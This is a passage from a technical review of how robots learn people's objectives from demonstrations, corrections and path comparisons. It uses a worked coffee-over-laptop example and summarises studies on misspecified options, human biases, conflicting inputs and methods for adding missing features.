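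When a person guides an arm by hand, they can't always bend it the way a planner can. Suppose they can't fold the elbow far enough for path B, so their only options are A, over the laptop, and C, the wide detour. Choosing C shows only that their weight on the laptop is larger than their weight on length. A robot that assumes B was possible infers that the laptop weight is more than 2.5 times the length weight, and will make needlessly long detours in other scenes.

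The damage can be much worse. Suppose the person can't bend their elbow and can only swing their outstretched arm along one of two long paths, D and E. The robot compares the motion it sees with the paths from its own planner.

| Path | Length | Laptop proximity | Cost, "laptop" | Possible for the person | In the robot's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.24 | No | Yes |
| B | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.94 | No | Yes |
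| C | 1.8 | 0.0 | 1.08 | No | Yes |
| D | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.60 | Yes | Yes |
| E | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.04 | Yes | No |

Suppose a person with the "laptop" weights, (0.6, 0.8), can choose only between paths D and E, and picks D, the better one. The robot wrongly assumes that they chose from A, B, C and D. Its hypotheses are "laptop" and the reverse, (−0.6, −0.8), with equal priors and a beta of 5. D then has a probability of 2% under "laptop" and 78% under the reverse, so the robot becomes 97% sure that the person likes long paths close to the laptop. If it had compared D with E alone, it would have been 90% sure of "laptop".

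If the robot's hypotheses included no negative weights, it couldn't draw this conclusion, and its situational confidence would fall instead. Freedman and colleagues also note that a robot can easily detect a demonstration outside its set of options, and should then fall back on some safe behaviour. The robot in this example doesn't detect this, because it added D to its comparison as soon as it saw it.

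They tested such errors in four simulated grid worlds with lava, where a simulated person always gave the best demonstration available. They measured regret against a robot that knew the person's real options. The median regret was zero for every type of error, so most mistakes about the options did not change what the robot did.

When only the robot's set contained the best option, but that set left out some of the person's options, as with D and E, the average regret was 2.06 and the worst was 24.7. The average was only 0.23 when the robot's set included all of the person's options plus a better one.

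If the person would demonstrate the same path from either set, errors can cancel out on average. Swapping the robot's set and the person's set then turns a loss into an equal gain, so the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely. With real limits on people's movements, the two are unlikely to be equally common, because a planner can generally do more with an arm than a person holding it can.

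Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a large set of options when in doubt. In the example, adding E reduces the odds in favour of the reversed weights from 37:1 to less than 5:1, but the robot is still wrong. A larger set can also cause trouble if it contains many near-copies of one path. It would be safer to find out what people can do with the arm, for example by having them try its range before they teach it.

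### Biases that reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of imperfect people, including short-sighted ones, optimists, and people who overestimate their control over events. They created each kind by changing one part of a perfect planner's calculation. The robot then used exact Bayesian inference to work out each person's objective, so any failure came from the person or from the robot's model of them.

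When the robot assumed the Boltzmann model for everybody, its estimates could be worse than its prior, so it would have done better to ignore the person. In one grid world, a person walks to a small prize nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. The Boltzmann robot infers that the small prize must be worth nearly as much to them as the large one. Hong and colleagues found in their experiments that small errors in the model do little damage. These results don't contradict that finding, because the biases here were often far from the Boltzmann model.

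For seven of the eight kinds of bias, some degree of bias made people more informative than perfect planners, provided the robot knew the bias exactly. A perfect planner may do the same thing under many different objectives, like the flawless coffee carrier who demonstrates B every time.

Chan and colleagues also simulated drivers with four possible objectives. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the robot learned almost nothing about which objective they had. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged otherwise, so the robot learned a good deal about their objective.

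The robot may not need to know the person's bias exactly. A robot that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than assuming there was none.

But the robot still needs a way to determine the type. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from demonstrations, but Chan and colleagues describe the benefit over the Boltzmann model as very limited. Shah's group blamed their neural networks, which were less reliable than exact planning. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's group also concluded that biases are difficult to learn without prior knowledge, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

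Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they teach a robot, so that it can learn more from them. In the coffee scene, the person would head straight for the laptop with a full cup and swerve at the last moment. They tested this idea only on simulated people.

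## What should a robot conclude when demonstrations and corrections disagree?

A person guides the robot's arm along path B, around the laptop. The next day the robot carries their coffee along the same path, and the person pushes the arm onto path A, straight over the laptop. B is better only if the weight on avoiding the laptop is more than half the weight on path length, and A is better only if it is less than half. No weights make both choices right, so either the person made a mistake or the robot has misunderstood something.

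### Multiplying the evidence

Because Jeon and colleagues treat every input as a choice from its own set of options, a robot can combine inputs by multiplying their probabilities:

P(both inputs given theta) = P(demonstration given theta, beta for demonstrations) × P(push given theta, beta for pushes)

Each factor is a Boltzmann fraction with its own options and beta. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) describes six kinds of feedback this way, including demonstrations and corrections.

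For the demonstration, the options are the three paths. For the push, they should be all the other pushes the person could have given. To keep the arithmetic short, we can use a simpler version that Jeon and colleagues call an improvement, in which the person chooses only between the robot's plan and the path after the push. Moving from B to A lowers the cost by 0.3 under "short" and raises it by 0.3 under "laptop". With a beta of 5 for demonstrations and 4.6 for pushes, the probabilities are:

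| Input | Under "short" | Under "laptop" | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of B | 18% | 58% | 3.2 to 1 for "laptop" |
| Push from B to A | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 for "short" |

If both hypotheses start at 50%, the demonstration raises "laptop" to 76% and the push then lowers it to 44%. The robot has seen two fairly strong pieces of evidence that contradict each other, but its probabilities are almost the same as if it had seen none. Even five demonstrations of B and five pushes onto A would leave "laptop" at about 26%, which still looks like ordinary doubt.

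A robot that considers every pair of weights of length one finds a compromise instead. The weights that best explain both inputs are about (0.91, 0.42), which make A and B almost equally good. Some people may well feel that way about the two paths, but the robot would reach the same conclusion about a person who cared a great deal about the laptop on Monday and not at all on Tuesday.

The robot could detect the clash by checking whether one objective explains the inputs better than two separate ones. With a single objective, the average probability of the two inputs together is 0.13 (0.58 × 0.20 under "laptop", 0.18 × 0.80 under "short"). If the demonstration and the push came from unrelated objectives, it would be 0.38 × 0.50, or 0.19. One input of each kind therefore favours separate objectives by only 1.5 to 1, which is weak evidence, but five of each favour them by about 130 to 1. Jeon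 and colleagues don't include this check, although it uses only numbers the robot has already computed.

They describe a stricter version of their method that would expose the clash at once. It assumes people always choose perfectly, so each input rules out some objectives. In a case study with a simulated arm, they began with 1,371 possible weightings of efficiency, distance from a person and distance from the table. A hand-written objective that worked in two scenes ruled out many of these, but some of the rest behaved badly in two other scenes. One improved path and one comparison between two paths then ruled out all the bad ones. The inputs in that study all came from the same true weights, so they could not contradict each other. In the coffee scene, the demonstration and the push would together rule out every objective. The Boltzmann model avoids this by allowing for mistakes, but then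 the robot never detects a contradiction.

### The answer depends on how far the robot trusts each input

Suppose the designer thinks people push carelessly and halves the beta for pushes. The push then has a probability of 67% under "short" and 33% under "laptop", so it favours "short" by only 2 to 1, and the final probability of "laptop" rises from 44% to 62%. Halving the beta for demonstrations instead would lower it to 28%. A robot that plans with its average weights takes path B if "laptop" is above 50% and path A if below. Whether the robot carries hot coffee over the laptop therefore depends on the two betas, which designers have mostly set by habit, often to the same value for every kind of input.

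In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested whether it helps to measure these numbers by fitting a separate beta to each kind of input. Seven people steered a dot across a grid of coloured squares, with each colour worth a stated number of points. Demonstrating was deliberately hard, because the program ran at six steps a second and the dot kept sliding if nobody pressed a key. Participants also compared pairs of finished paths, with no time limit and a count of the squares of each colour.

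For each of five such objectives, the researchers fitted beta to the person's inputs for the other four. This significantly improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, compared with fixing beta at 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly anyway. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose which kind of input to ask for (p = 0.0001). The 35 trials came from only seven people, so these results are probably less certain than the p-values suggest.

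Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with two biases at once, short-sightedness and a fixation on the most intense moments. They measured regret on a scale where 0 is ideal behaviour and 1 is no better than random. Regret was 0.37 with the default beta, 0.11 with a fitted one, and 0.05 for a robot given the exact biases. Fitting beta didn't help with simulated optimists, whose behaviour no single beta described well.

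Ghosal and colleagues found that assuming too high a beta does more damage than assuming one that is too low. For example, someone who cares about the laptop might slip and demonstrate path A. Under the "laptop" objective, path A has a probability of 28% with beta at 1, 13% with beta at 5, and 0.2% with beta at 20. A robot that assumes too high a beta therefore treats the slip as near proof that the person doesn't care about the laptop. If the person makes no mistakes, the true objective remains among the best explanations at any beta, so assuming a low value does less harm. They therefore recommend erring on the low side.

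That is good advice for a single kind of input. When demonstrations and corrections disagree, lowering the beta for one gives the other more influence. Lowering both is more even-handed, but the robot then learns less from every demonstration and correction.

The study covered demonstrations, comparisons and, in simulation only, emergency stops. It did not include physical corrections, so it doesn't show what beta to use for a push. A single value for everybody might not work well, since the beta that Bobu and colleagues estimated from pushes varied widely even when the robot had the right feature. A fitted beta also measures only how much an input scatters. If someone always errs in the same direction, a lower beta makes the robot less sure of the wrong answer without moving it towards the right one.

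### Learning from all three kinds of input without features

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, combine the inputs without a list of features. A neural network assigns a cost to each state of the robot and its surroundings, and the cost of a trajectory is the sum along the way. To train the network, they turn every input into comparisons between something the person chose and an alternative:

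loss = −log( exp(−C(chosen)) / (exp(−C(chosen)) + exp(−C(alternative))) )

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives both the same cost, 0.31 if the chosen one costs 1 less, and 1.31 if it costs 1 more. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total loss over all comparisons.

For a demonstration, the alternatives are versions of the demonstrated path with random smooth bends. A correction must score better than both the stretch of the robot's plan that it replaced and randomly bent versions of the corrected stretch. When the person ranks two of the robot's attempts, the alternative is the lower-ranked one. Mehta and Losey train three such networks and retrain them after every input. An optimiser then looks for the path with the lowest cost, usually between a given start and goal.

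This method treats a clash quite differently from multiplying probabilities over a few hypotheses. The demonstration of B only has to have a lower cost than slight variations of B. The push onto A has to have a lower cost than slight variations of A, and also than the part of B that it replaced. A flexible network can satisfy all of these comparisons by giving both paths a low cost and A the lower one. The robot then follows the push and takes path A, though nobody decided that it should, because the training never compares the demonstration with a path as different as A. Mehta and Losey let the designer weight the three kinds of input by changing the number of comparisons for each, and they weight them equally in their experiments. In this example, even a very different weighting might change little.

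They first tested the method with 15 simulated people, who taught a seven-jointed arm to carry coffee close to a table or away from a laptop. Every version of the robot got six inputs. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings led to significantly lower regret than six inputs of one kind or three each of two kinds. With that mix, the robot did about as well as one that used Jeon and colleagues' approach and had all the right features (p = 0.548).

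Six corrections also led to lower regret than six demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing, since the simulated people gave all their demonstrations before the robot learned anything, while each correction responded to its latest attempt. Demonstrations might have done better if people had given them one at a time and seen the robot's progress in between, so the result is not clear evidence that corrections work better for teaching robots.

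Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm, five for each of three tasks. The tasks were to keep a cup close to the table, keep the arm away from the person's body, or scoop something up and pour it out. Everyone used the new method and three older ones, starting from scratch each time. On the task of staying away from the body, the new method had lower regret than all three. On the other two tasks, it was significantly better than two of them but not significantly better than behaviour cloning. People thought the new method learned better than the others, but they weren't significantly more willing to use it again than behaviour cloning.

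With the new method, people gave two inputs of each kind, while with the older methods they gave either six demonstrations or two demonstrations and four rankings. Because the study changed the algorithm and the inputs together, it supports the combination but doesn't show how much the corrections contributed.

### Why would someone contradict their own demonstration?

If a robot knew why the demonstrations and corrections disagreed, it would know how to respond. The coffee example can illustrate several possible reasons, though some involve a different push from the one above.

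| Reason | In the coffee scene | A possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| An error in one input | The person's hand slipped | It doesn't happen again |
| A changed mind | The laptop is broken now and waiting for the bin | Recent inputs agree with each other but not with older ones |
| A local repair | The arm was skimming the laptop and the person pushed it partly clear | The new path is better than the robot's plan but worse than the demonstrated one |
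| A feature neglected while demonstrating | The person was too busy keeping the cup upright to watch the laptop | Demonstrations vary widely in the feature that the push changed |
| A missing feature | A guest is sitting beside path B | Pushes come only in some situations, and the robot's features don't explain which |

Some errors are systematic. Mehta and Losey describe a person who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. Repeating the demonstration would only make the robot more confident in the wrong goal. They suggest looking for a bias that appears in one kind of input but not in another. This person, for example, could still watch two finished paths and say which ends in the right place. They leave building a robot that does this to future work.

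Habits can have the same effect. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, cite a study by Basu and others in which people preferred a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they did themselves. If such a person demonstrates their own driving and later corrects the car to slow down, their preference hasn't changed, because the demonstration showed how they drive rather than how they want the car to drive.

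A push that only partly fixes the robot's path can support or contradict the demonstration, depending on which paths the robot compares the result with. Suppose the arm is about to skim the laptop on a path with length 1.1 and proximity 1.2, and the person pushes it partly clear, onto a path with length 1.2 and proximity 0.6. If the robot compares the new path with its original plan, the push has a probability of 87% under "laptop" and 39% under "short", so it supports the demonstration. If the robot treats the new path as the person's ideal and compares it with A, B and C, the same push has a probability of 14% under "laptop" and 23% under "short", so it contradicts the demonstration, even though the person was trying to protect the laptop.

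Wang and Fitzgerald argue that the path produced by any correction may be only an acceptable recovery from wherever the robot had got to, so they treat it as better than the path it replaced but not necessarily the best. Mehta and Losey's method only partly does this, because it also trains the network to prefer the corrected stretch to every small variation of it, including variations that would have taken the cup further from the laptop.

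If someone neglected a feature while demonstrating, a later correction to that feature doesn't really contradict the demonstrations, which gave little information about it. Merker and colleagues look for neglected features in the variation between demonstrations, but a person who doesn't care about a feature produces the same variation.

A missing feature is more dangerous because extra input can make the robot's behaviour worse. Mehta and Losey simulated 500 people who each gave one demonstration and then answered ten questions about which of two paths they preferred. They compared their own network, which used no features, with Bıyık and colleagues' method, which relies on a list of them. Bıyık and colleagues' method did better when it had all three features. When one was missing, it did worse than the network, and the robot's behaviour got worse as the answers came in because the method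 attributed each answer to the two features it had.

Most of these signs appear only after repeated input. One demonstration and one push fit nearly every row of the table. The person's choice to push when they could have done something else may give the robot one more clue.

Multiplying the probabilities of the inputs assumes that they are independent once we know the objective. This is reasonable if the robot decides which kind of input to ask for, but it fails if the person decides, because that decision, which Jeon and colleagues call a meta-choice, is also evidence about what the person wants. In a simulated grid world, people could either push a robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible push led through lava. After being switched off there, a robot that took into account the person's choice not to push it became surer that lava was bad than a robot that ignored that choice.

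In the coffee scene, a person who no longer wants path B at all could stop the arm and demonstrate the task again, so a single push suggests a smaller complaint. Mehta and Losey's user study offers slight evidence of this behaviour. With two of the older methods, participants could correct just part of the robot's motion after the first two demonstrations, but they kept demonstrating the whole task because the robot was still so far from what they wanted.

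A robot shouldn't read too much into whether a person gives a demonstration or a correction, because people may push its arm simply because it is within reach. When Jeon and colleagues simulated people who chose the type of input at random, a robot that treated that choice as evidence ended up with badly distorted estimates.

### Should the correction win?

Corrections have the advantage of being recent. The person has seen what the robot does and has made the effort to change it at a particular point on the path. When they gave the demonstration, they could only guess what the robot would learn from it, and they had to control the whole arm for the whole task. If someone wants a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do, for example, only their corrections would reflect that.

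Demonstrations have the advantage of showing the whole task, whatever the robot would have done by itself, while pushes come mostly where the robot goes wrong. If the robot always passes too close to the laptop but happens to carry the cup at the right height, the person will often push it away from the laptop but never correct the cup's height, even if they care more about height. Pushes can also be mistakes, like the needless corrections in Wang and colleagues' shape-sorting experiment.

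It would help to know which input people stand by when their demonstrations and physical corrections conflict, but almost no studies seem to have compared the two from the same people on the same task. Bobu and colleagues collected both, but from different groups of people. Mehta and Losey's participants each gave both, but the paper reports only what the robot learned from all the input together. Ghosal and colleagues compared kinds of input from the same seven people, but didn't include physical corrections. Pang and colleagues come closer: their robot kept a cup more level after corrections replaced most of its demonstrations. This shows that corrections can teach something demonstrations left out, but not which to believe when they contradict each other. To find that out, researchers would have to ask the participants afterwards.

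A robot can also ask the person what they prefer. Bıyık and colleagues start with demonstrations to get a rough idea of the objective, then show the person pairs of paths and ask which is better. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan (2019) argues for combining the two methods because good demonstrations are hard to get from robot users and learning from either-or answers alone is very slow. Bıyık and colleagues choose questions that are informative and that people can answer, and the robot stops asking when the next answer would be worth less than the effort of giving it.

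In the coffee scene, the robot could show the person paths A and B and ask which they prefer. With a beta of 5 for the answer, choosing B would raise the probability of "laptop" from 44% to 78%, and choosing A would lower it to 15%. The answer also reflects what the person wants today, which helps if they have changed their mind. It would still mislead the robot if the real reason was the guest beside path B, unless the person mentions the guest.

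Bıyık and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a robot should collect demonstrations before asking people to compare pairs of paths, and Jeon and colleagues found the same order best in simulated grid worlds. Ghosal and colleagues disagree that this always holds. In their simulations, demonstrations were more informative when people were good at giving them, and comparisons were more informative when people were not. A clumsy demonstrator picks almost at random from a huge number of paths, most of which reveal little, while a well-chosen question offers only two paths, and either choice reveals something. When a demonstration and a push contradict each other, asking a question therefore seems a better next step than requesting another demonstration, especially if the person found the first one difficult.

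If nobody is available to answer, the robot can follow the push now but be slower to change its objective. The arm yields, and the coffee goes over the laptop this once because somebody is holding the arm and watching. On the next trip, the robot goes around the laptop again. If the person pushes it onto path A a second time, "laptop" falls to 17%, and after a third push it is below 5%. Waiting for the second push makes some extra work for a person who has changed their mind, but it may save the laptop if the first push was a slip.

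## Can the robot repair its own set of hypotheses?

If a person keeps pushing the arm off path B because a guest is sitting beside it, more pushes won't teach the robot why, because it has no feature for distance to the guest and needs one. If the person cares about the laptop but was too busy keeping the cup level to show it, the robot already has the right feature and only lacks good evidence about it.

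The two repairs need different help from the person. Someone has to teach the robot a new feature before it can add it. When the robot needs more evidence about an existing feature, it can work out on its own which one the person neglected and then ask about it.

### Showing the robot a new feature

Full demonstrations teach a missing feature inefficiently because each one mixes that feature with everything else the person wants. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot instead asks for feature traces whenever its situational confidence in a correction is low. To give a trace, the person moves the robot's arm from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach closeness to their body, they would start with the cup over their lap and move it away until they felt comfortable, then do the same at other heights and in other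 directions.

The person doesn't have to put a number on anything. The method assumes that the feature falls along each trace, and that all traces start at about the same high value and end at about the same low one. A neural network gives every position s a value phi(s), and training minimises

loss = − (sum of ln p over ordered pairs) − ½ × (sum of ln(p × (1 − p)) over matched pairs)

p = exp(phi(s)) / (exp(phi(s)) + exp(phi(s')))

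In an ordered pair, s comes before s' on the same trace. The pair's loss is 0.47 if the network scores the earlier position 0.5 higher, 0.69 if it scores both the same, and 0.97 if it scores the earlier position 0.5 lower. A matched pair consists of the starts of two traces or the ends of two traces, and its loss is smallest when the network gives both positions the same value. Because p is the Boltzmann model applied to two positions, unsteadiness in the person's hand has little effect on what the network learns.

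A few traces give the network many training pairs. They averaged 31 positions in the extended study, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022). A trace of that length contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten of them provide 4,650, plus 90 matched pairs. The robot then adds the new feature with a weight of zero and updates that weight using the earlier push it couldn't explain, so someone who pushed the arm away from their lap doesn't have to do it again.

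Someone who knew how the method works taught six features to a seven-jointed arm. Four traces were enough to teach it distance from the table or from a laptop. A feature that penalised passing over or between two objects needed more traces, and the network learned only its general shape. Training on positions and orientations together was hard because the network picked up accidental correlations between them, so the researchers gave it one or the other. This is awkward when a feature is missing, because somebody has to know in advance whether it depends on position or orientation.

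Bobu and colleagues then compared traces with demonstrations on three tasks, in each of which the robot lacked one feature. For the comparison, a second network learned the objective from full demonstrations and could also use the known features. The objective learned from traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data (p < 0.0001) and led to better paths (p = 0.0001). Each method got at most ten traces or demonstrations, which is very little for a network that has to learn everything from demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues say that more data might close the gap but would require more work from the person.

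Twelve people new to the method also taught three features. They dragged a simulated arm with a mouse because the pandemic ruled out using the real one. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's. When expert corrections set the weights, these features still led to better objectives than an expert's demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage was less clear in the extended study when the robot started with no features and novices taught it all of them.

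Here the robot detects that a feature is missing, but the person has to know which one. Bobu and colleagues consider this a fair assumption about someone who has just corrected the robot, but they didn't test it, because they told participants which features to teach. They also point out that a feature such as comfort may be too abstract for people to demonstrate. The robot also never asks for traces if a known feature happens to explain the input, as the laptop feature did for the first five demonstrations of path B.

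### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Traces can be ambiguous in the same way as pushes. Suppose the arm is above the laptop, with a cup 10 centimetres to the right of it. The person cares only about the laptop and drags the arm 50 centimetres to the left.

| | Arm to laptop | Arm to cup |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 cm | 10 cm |
| After dragging the arm 50 cm to the left | 50 cm | 60 cm |
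| After moving the laptop 50 cm to the left instead | 50 cm | 10 cm |

Dragging the arm increases its distance from both the laptop and the cup, so either object could be the reason for the correction. A trace that passes right over the cup would show that being near the cup is fine. But as long as neither object moves, the robot still can't tell "above the laptop" from "10 centimetres to the left of the cup", which stop being the same place as soon as somebody picks up the laptop. If the person moves the laptop while the arm's motion stays the same, only the laptop's position relative to the arm changes, so the robot can rule out the cup as an explanation.

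Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, built a method called FERRET on this idea. The robot repeats a fixed motion while the person rearranges the scene in extended reality until the motion is acceptable. FERRET then uses the edits as feature traces. The researchers compared the network from Feature Expansive Reward Learning with three new models. One, the relational model, receives the arm's position relative to each object, along with the object's type and properties, and scores every object separately. The other two are graph models that infer such relations themselves, including relations between objects.

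With only the laptop to avoid, all four models learned the feature from traces of the arm. With a cup next to the laptop, all four failed and assigned high values to the area where both objects had stood. When the traces came from moving the laptop, the relational model learned something close to the true feature. Both graph models marked far too wide an area, and the older network could not link the feature to the laptop. The relational model has an advantage here because moving an object to the left changes the model's input in the same way as moving the arm to the right.

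The older network did best elsewhere, but not in a test where the robot had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. It had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for open and closed cups, while the graph models came close to zero error with the closed cup.

Ngui and colleagues produced all the traces themselves and have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether people would think of editing the scene, or would edit it this cleanly. In the example, the edit also moved the laptop away from the cup. Somebody who just dislikes having an open cup beside a laptop would make the same edit, so it identifies the object but not necessarily why the object matters. The relational model includes only pairs of arm and object, so it can't represent that alternative.

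FERRET has no test for missing features, so the person has to notice the problem. They don't have to name the missing feature, but they must be able to move whatever it depends on. Someone worried about hot coffee near their body could move their chair, provided the robot treats the person as one of the objects. Properties such as "open" or "fragile" come from a list the researchers wrote by hand, and the person's edit can't add to that list.

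Sometimes a robot has the right feature but ignores the circumstances in which it matters. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, teach the robot these circumstances by showing a person two situations and asking in which one the robot better respects a single feature. For example, the person might answer that the robot respects the feature better when it holds an empty cup close to a laptop than when it holds a full one there. In simulations, the robot then needed a tenth as many questions about overall preferences as the comparison methods to reach the same accuracy. Somebody still has to know which feature depends on the circumstances, although twelve people in a user study were able to teach their own preferences when given the right questions.

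### Putting the feature into words

A person can often say in a second what would take several traces to show. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, has a language model write code for any new feature that a person's complaint requires. The model can also broaden features and remove irrelevant ones. When a person says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a feature for distance to the laptop, broadens it to cover all electronics, and removes a feature about a wooden bowl. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary demonstrations.

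The researchers tested these edits in a small grid world, on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour and 0 the worst. When a task required all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and a method that could only add features scored 0.69. A language model that rewrote the whole list in one go scored 0.78, and it scored only 0.64 on the simplest task, which required one new feature. In another test, a simulated robot arm received five corrections in sequence, with different objects on the table each time. FLEX kept its performance while the other methods got worse. They accumulated irrelevant features and fitted the latest scene too closely.

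Twelve people then typed corrections to a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly better at understanding what they meant than the method that only adds features (p = 0.006) and one that only removes them (p = 0.031). They saw the robot's path beside the path it should have taken, which made problems easier to spot than they would be at home. The person has to notice the problem, because the robot doesn't attempt a repair until someone corrects it.

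FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, which the researchers say fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Someone whose wooden bowl is an heirloom might have to explain this again after every complaint about something else. FLEX also uses words only to decide which features matter, so if the person says "stay even further away from the laptop", it doesn't raise the weight on that feature.

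### If the person can't name it

A robot can also detect that a feature is missing without any complaint from the person, and use a language model to suggest what it is. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the robot gives the model the person's demonstration and its own best path, and prompts it for one feature that explains the difference. The robot adds that feature, relearns the weights, plans a new path, and repeats the process until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

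The results depended heavily on which feature was missing. When the researchers moved the relevant object after training, a simulated arm scored 0.93 on the same 0-to-1 scale if the missing feature was distance to the laptop, but 0.53 if it was distance to the person. A language model that wrote the whole objective without seeing any demonstration also scored 0.53, and random paths scored 0.38. These are averages over a few test scenes, but they suggest that the robot would do poorly with the person who wants hot coffee kept away from their lap.

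The robot in these experiments also had help deciding when to stop, because it compared its path with the demonstration using the true features, which a real robot wouldn't know. A path can match the demonstration perfectly in length and distance to the laptop and still pass over somebody's lap. Peng and colleagues suggest that ideally a person would judge whether the robot's behaviour is now right.

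Vague words can still help if the robot interprets them together with a demonstration. In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a person says only "Stay away". A language model compares their demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the robot should stay away from. If several objects fit, it returns all of them. It then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, and training penalises the learned objective if its output changes when the other numbers do. *Masked IRL* improved on earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations by up to 15%, with up to 4.7 times less data. *QuickLAP* (2025) similarly combines a corrective push with the person's explanation of why they made it.

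### Getting evidence about a neglected feature

If the robot already has the right feature, it can find the gap without being told. With a separate beta for each feature, as Merker and colleagues propose, the Boltzmann model becomes

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−(beta₁ × theta₁ × Phi₁ + beta₂ × theta₂ × Phi₂ + ...))

A beta near zero removes its feature from the sum. The robot uses the variation between demonstrations to work out which features the person probably neglected:

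P(neglected features given the variation) ∝ P(neglected features) × product over all features of P(variation in that feature given whether it was neglected)

Suppose the cup's distance from the laptop varies so much that this variation is five times as likely if the person neglected the laptop as if they paid attention to it. Suppose also that the cup's tilt varies so little that this is ten times as likely if they paid attention to tilt as if they neglected it. If all four combinations of attention and neglect were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person neglected only the laptop is 50/66, or about 76%.

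The number of combinations doubles with every feature, so a language model first removes the features that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task. In simulation, it had to separate four relevant features from the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. This reduces pointless questions, but it again fails people with unusual preferences, such as the owner of the heirloom bowl.

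The simulated people gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the relevant features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. When they had ignored one feature, the robot learned their objective faster by asking about the features it had identified as ignored than by asking about random ones. It did nearly as well as a robot that knew which feature they had ignored. When they had ignored two, the robot still learned faster than with random questions, but how much faster depended on which two.

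The study with a real Franka arm is harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 1, the robot's behaviour improved by 0.021 when it named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it just asked for more demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed people its own path. These differences are significant, but the conditions also differed in how the robot used the new demonstrations. It gave one feature a high beta and the others low ones only when it had named that feature, on the assumption that people had followed the request. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p at least 0.183). Without the weighting, demonstrations given after the robot named a feature made its behaviour worse by 0.017.

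So most of the benefit seems to have come from the robot knowing what the new demonstrations were about, rather than from better demonstrations. People followed the request, and the features the robot hadn't named mostly varied more as a result. But when people were told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some kept as far away as possible, while others showed a safe working distance and ended up closer than before. Five of the twelve people preferred this kind of request, and another five preferred to see the robot's path, which gave them something concrete to fix.

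### Asking which path is better

Requesting more demonstrations relies on a person who already struggled to demonstrate the feature. In the follow-up by Merker and colleagues, the robot instead asks the person to compare pairs of paths, so they only have to recognise what they want. The robot discards its estimates for neglected features, keeps those for well-taught ones, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should be most informative.

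Compared with the usual way of choosing questions, this improved the learned behaviour by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across 20 simulated cases. The largest gain came after four questions in a kitchen scene where the simulated person had neglected both their distance from a utensil and whether it pointed at them.

Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two coffee-carrying tasks. They saw the paths in simulation because a real arm might do something dangerous while showing a bad one. Discarding the unreliable estimates and naming the feature both helped (p < 0.001 for each), and naming it also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002). People rated the physical demand at 3.8, while the separate group who had guided the arm by hand rated it at 31.7. The difference in overall workload wasn't significant.

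Naming the feature can lead people to judge two paths only by distance to the laptop, and then their answers don't show how much the laptop matters compared with everything else. In simulations with one neglected feature, the benefit of naming it peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to decide for themselves how to balance the features.

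The robot in the user study also knew for certain which feature it needed to ask about. A robot that misidentifies the feature could discard good evidence about one the person had taught well. In the simulations, such mistakes made the robot behave worse until it had asked enough questions to recover.

### Choosing the wrong repair

A missing feature can also mislead the robot about the features it does have. If the person demonstrates path B five times to keep coffee away from their body, the distance to the laptop doesn't vary, so the robot infers that they taught that distance carefully.

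If the person moves their chair between demonstrations, their paths will pass the laptop at varying distances, and the robot will ask about the laptop. Suppose it shows them paths A and B with the chair and the laptop back in their original places. They choose B because it stays 90 centimetres from their body instead of 60. With a beta of 5, this answer multiplies the odds in favour of "laptop" by about 4.5, even though the person doesn't care about the laptop.

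Checking situational confidence before asking might prevent this, but none of the methods above combines the two tests. Merker and colleagues propose a simpler safeguard for future work: first asking whether the named feature matters to the person at all. The person could then say that the laptop is fine but they don't want coffee over their lap, and a system like FLEX could use those words to add the missing feature.

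## Do robots that learn a policy directly avoid the problem?

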